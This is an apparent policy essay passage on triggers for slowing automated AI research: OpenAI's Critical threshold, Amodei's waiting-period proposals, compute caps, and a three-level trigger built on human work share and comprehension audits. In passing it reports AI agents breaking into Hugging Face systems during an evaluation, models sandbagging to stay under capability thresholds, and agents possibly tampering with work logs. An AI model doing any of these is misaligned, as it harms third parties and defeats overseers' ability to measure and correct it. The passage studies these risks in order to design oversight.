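OpenAI has put a Critical threshold into practice once, for cybersecurity. In July 2026, its agents broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal evaluation. One expert told Fortune (2026) that the threshold might require a more severe flaw, such as one that gives an attacker control of a computer's operating system. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if the attack didn't meet the threshold, OpenAI needed to explain much more about how it worked.

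In August, OpenAI decided that its Astra model might have reached the Critical level. It paused certain frontier training, as Kanchwala reports in *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. On September 1, more than five weeks after Fortune's article, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model met the threshold and needed stronger safeguards. Constantin reports that the company's new monitoring alone requires about 20% more compute.

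The threshold did change OpenAI's actions, at some expense. But its wording was loose enough to allow weeks of dispute, and the result was a partial pause and then a release with more protection. A trigger based on human work would be harder to apply, because companies don't yet agree on how to measure that work.

### Proposals to keep people involved

In 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Unlike the companies' thresholds, the rule they proposed is about what people do. An AI system could copy or improve itself only with "explicit human approval and assistance".

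Approval and assistance are separate conditions. A manager can meet the first by clicking "approve" on an agent's plan for the next model. Assistance requires someone to do part of the work, but the statement doesn't specify how much. Every frontier AI company still complies under a loose reading, since people choose the research priorities and decide when to start training. A strict reading might require a company to stop a fully automated experiment that changed one setting in a small model.

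Setting a minimum for human involvement, in hours or in understanding, would make the rule more precise. Bodkin and colleagues describe a 2026 proposal by Lin and colleagues for a "Cognitive Integrity Threshold", a level of understanding below which human oversight is no longer meaningful. People would have to show periodically, without help from AI, that they were still above it. A minimum number of hours would be easier to check but would protect less, because tired reviewers can work a full week without understanding what they approve. Comprehension audits turn the threshold for understanding into a rule for halting work that its own team can't explain.

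### Proposals to slow the loop

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because the Hugging Face attack showed what misaligned agents might do with greater capabilities. He wrote that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He thinks an extra year or two of work on current models could now greatly reduce the risk.

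The plan had three steps. First, companies would admit embedded evaluators, who could verify any promise to slow down. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, the governments of those countries would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. The plan also included capability checkpoints, at which a company couldn't train or deploy a more capable model unless its safety and security had improved to match.

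The second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Under the speed limit, a company that trained a model with significantly greater capabilities would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the capabilities of later models. A government agency could lengthen the wait.

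During the wait, researchers would keep using the previous model. The human share of their work could still fall as they learned to use that model better, but a new model wouldn't reduce that share until people had had some time to study it.

As an experiment, Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait before using a new model for capabilities research. The wait applies to every model that advances the frontier of capabilities, but safety researchers can use the model immediately. The wait could get longer over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

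The AI Futures Project prefers a cap on the compute that companies may use for AI R&D, along with a mandatory lag before they use new models for research. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that caps are more promising than capability checkpoints. A cap works whether people or agents run the experiments, and nobody has to judge how dangerous a model is. But better use of compute can weaken a cap. If agents got 2.3 times as much out of each experiment, as Claude did compared with experts in TasteVal, they would more than make up for a cap that halved the available compute.

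The AI Futures Project would go further and pause AI R&D as soon as possible, then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown with China. If the talks failed because China was determined to race, it would resume development as slowly as it could without losing to China. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", since it could let authoritarian states build advanced AI first and would delay great benefits. The underlying disagreement is about how long it would take to make AI safe. Amodei thinks an extra year or two would help greatly, while Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China.

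OpenAI has moved in a similar direction to Anthropic. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement-learning run. *People must remain in control of the future*, which OpenAI published on the same day as Amodei's second essay, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Neither document sets a minimum for human work.

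### How much time a delay buys

Anthropic's decision to postpone its next pre-training run by at least six weeks sounds larger than a 14-day wait. In the AI Futures Project's model, it does far less:

| Measure | What it postpones | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| One pre-training run starts six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait for every new model | AI that can fully automate AI R&D | about 2 weeks |
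| | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | about 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | AI that can fully automate AI R&D | about 2 months |
| | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians of wide ranges, and Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect of the six-week delay. The effect is small mainly because research continues during the delay. Anthropic's staff and agents can keep improving the methods for the next model, then use those improvements when the run begins. A waiting period, by contrast, slows the research itself, and does so again with each new model.

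Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They say even a 60-day wait has so little effect because researchers carry on with an AI model that is only slightly behind. The two sets of estimates agree fairly well, but they come from one model, so the agreement doesn't make that model more credible.

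A single delay to pre-training is therefore a very inefficient way to gain time. A six-week delay that gains two or three days requires 14 to 21 days of delay for each day gained. At that ratio, gaining a year would take 14 to 21 years. By contrast, a 60-day wait gains 126 days, or about two days for each day of waiting. If the gain grew in proportion, a wait of roughly six months for every new model would gain the year that Amodei hopes for.

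The six weeks that Anthropic gave itself for security and alignment work could still make the next model safer, even if the timetable hardly changes. The estimate is a reason not to use the delay as a model for a trigger's final stage, which is meant to let oversight catch up with research.

The mathematician Olle Häggström considers even the waiting period far too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, with Amodei offering to slow to 85 when he should stop. The comparison assumes that nobody can tell how close the edge is. Better measurement would weaken it, but the companies' current measurements still leave much uncertain.

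### What a human-share trigger could add

A company has to train a model for weeks or months before it can test it, but work records are available throughout that time. If agents begin to make decisions that people used to make, a quarterly count could show the change before the next model is ready for testing.

Evidence is mixed on whether a falling human share gives early warning of faster AI progress. At Anthropic, the share of AI R&D led by Claude rose only after progress had sped up, so a trigger based on that share would have missed the start of the acceleration. The trigger might work better for the next acceleration, because most of the research still depends on human direction or approval, and removing those last human steps could speed it up far more than automating code did.

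A stronger argument is that the human share covers companies' internal use of AI. Many safety rules take effect when a company releases a model to the public, but Bodkin and colleagues observe that recent serious incidents involved unreleased models. A company can use a model for months to improve its successor before any outside customer has access to it, and a measure of who does the research would include that period.

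The count also doesn't depend on a model showing its full ability in a test. OpenAI lists sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, among the capabilities it is still studying, because a model that does this could stay below a capability threshold. It would be much harder for a model to hide that it was doing most of a company's experiments. Agents could still tamper with the logs, so evaluators would also need payrolls and interviews.

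### Objections and possible answers

If a law required people to do at least 20% of the hours, a company could get around it by hiring reviewers to approve work they hadn't read. Measuring how well people understand the work, as well as their hours, would make this harder. Liability could also help. Amodei, quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), wants companies that comply with AI legislation to remain liable for harm caused by carelessness. A company then couldn't defend itself merely by showing that it had employed enough reviewers. Neither measure would remove the incentive to employ people just to meet the requirement.

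A human-share trigger could also penalize useful automation. Anthropic found that if Claude had automatically reviewed every change to the company's code, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the claude.ai website. A company that lowered its human share by adding such reviews might become safer. The trigger could exclude safety work, as Anthropic's waiting period does, but many tools make work both safer and faster, such as software that finds bugs in training code. A review would therefore be a better response to a low human share than a penalty.

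The objection that the human share doesn't measure danger is harder to answer. A small laboratory could automate everything and still produce only weak models, while OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face when people still did essential parts of OpenAI's research. The human share gives some indication of whether people could notice and correct a problem, but little indication of how bad the problem would be. It can't justify a pause without separate evidence about capability or pace.

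A company that acts alone may also fall behind a less careful competitor. Amodei proposes coordination, but some agreements between competitors are legally difficult and would need government support. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (October 2026) likewise proposes combining collective action by companies with government measures that change their incentives. Reporting and outside review are a small enough burden for a company to begin alone. A long pause is a much larger one, and Lifland's point about China applies to it even if every American company takes part.

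Coordination among companies doesn't settle who should set the levels that trigger action. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX both responded favorably to Amodei's first essay, but questions whether the industry should police itself. Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed slowing down. Even a sincere proposal can favor the company in the lead, which is a good reason for someone outside the industry to set the levels.

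Researchers disagree about fixed limits. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from frontier AI companies and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. The interviewees were split on whether regulatory "red lines" were a good idea, but almost all favored measures to increase transparency. Academics were more skeptical of explosive growth than company researchers were. The interviews took place before the acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic, and views may have changed since.

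Bodkin and colleagues quote a participant who said that the more concrete a red line is, "the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger it is meant to prevent. For example, "people do less than 10% of the hours" is concrete, but a company could fall below 10% harmlessly or lose control while still above it. "People no longer steer the research" is closer to the danger, but honest experts could disagree about whether it had happened. The dispute over OpenAI's cybersecurity threshold arose from wording that left too much open to interpretation.

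A partial answer is to use concrete numbers to trigger an investigation, then rely on judgment to decide what its findings mean. This suits most of Field's participants, because the first stage is only disclosure. It doesn't fully satisfy the skeptics, because someone must still decide when to pause. Lifland thinks such contested judgments are unavoidable given the state of risk assessment, but would rather have a government make them than the companies.

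### A trigger with three levels

The following design uses invented numbers. It combines human hours (excluding safety research), the pace of progress, and comprehension audits.

| Indicator | Level 1: report | Level 2: outside review | Level 3: pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human hours per comparable project, relative to 2025 | 60% or less | 30% or less | 10% or less |
| Pace of capability gains, relative to 2025 | 1.5 times or more | 2.5 times or more | 4 times or more |
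| Audited work that its team can't explain | 5% or more | 10% or more | 20% or more |

Any one indicator can trigger level 1 or level 2. At level 1, the company reports all three figures to the government within 30 days and explains the change. At level 2, outside evaluators get the underlying records, and the company must produce a safety case before its next large training run.

Level 3 requires the pace and at least one other indicator to reach the last column. The company then stops training larger models and using new models for capabilities research until evaluators confirm that its staff can oversee the work. A low human share alone cannot trigger a pause, so a company that automates harmless work faces questions but doesn't have to stop.

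Suppose a company reports these results for one quarter:

- Human hours per project have fallen to 28% of the 2025 figure.
- Capabilities are improving 1.8 times as fast as in 2025.
- Two of 22 audited contributions failed, or 9%.

The hours warrant level 2, while the other two indicators warrant only level 1. Averaging the three might have hidden this difference, but under this rule the company goes to outside review.

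The evaluators first check whether the projects are still comparable, and find that the company has started dividing large projects into smaller ones. Under the old definition, human hours are at 40%, so the company returns to level 1. If the 28% had been right, the evaluators would then have asked which decisions people no longer made and whether the pace was about to rise.

They also find that the audits prove very little. With two failures in 22, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 29%, which covers every level in the table. They ask for 66 more audits. If six of those fail, the plausible range narrows to about 4% to 17%, which rules out level 3. At 52 hours each, the extra audits would take about 3,400 hours, which is less than a year's work for two people.

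### False alarms and misses

How much evidence each level should require depends on what acting costs and how much good it does. Let p be the chance that the danger is real, C the cost of acting, H the harm, and q the chance that acting prevents the harm. Acting is worthwhile if:

p > C / (q × H)

OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. With H at $500 billion and invented values for the rest:

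| Action | Cost | Chance it prevents the harm | Worthwhile if the chance of danger is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | $1 million | 1 in 1,000 | 0.2% |
| Outside review | $50 million | 1 in 50 | 0.5% |
| Pause in scaling and in research use of new models | $5 billion | 1 in 5 | 5% |
| Delay to one pre-training run | $2 billion | 1 in 200 | 80% |

If the mixed quarter suggests a 1% chance of real danger, the company should accept a review but not a pause, because 99 out of 100 such pauses would be false alarms costing $5 billion each. Failing to pause when the danger is real gives up a one-in-five chance of preventing $500 billion of harm, an expected loss of $100 billion. Twenty false pauses would cost as much as one such miss, so a sensible level 3 would produce several false alarms for every real one.

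A company that chose the levels that trigger action would tend to set them too high, even if it estimated its own losses honestly. This is because the company bears most of the losses from false alarms, while the public would bear most of the harm from a miss.

The last row shows why the AI Futures Project's estimate matters for the design. A pause that copied Anthropic's six-week delay would cost a lot and postpone dangerous capabilities by only a few days, so it would be worthwhile mainly if those weeks made the next model safer. For level 3 to produce a useful delay, it has to restrict the research use of new models as well as training, last for months, and bind the company's closest competitors.
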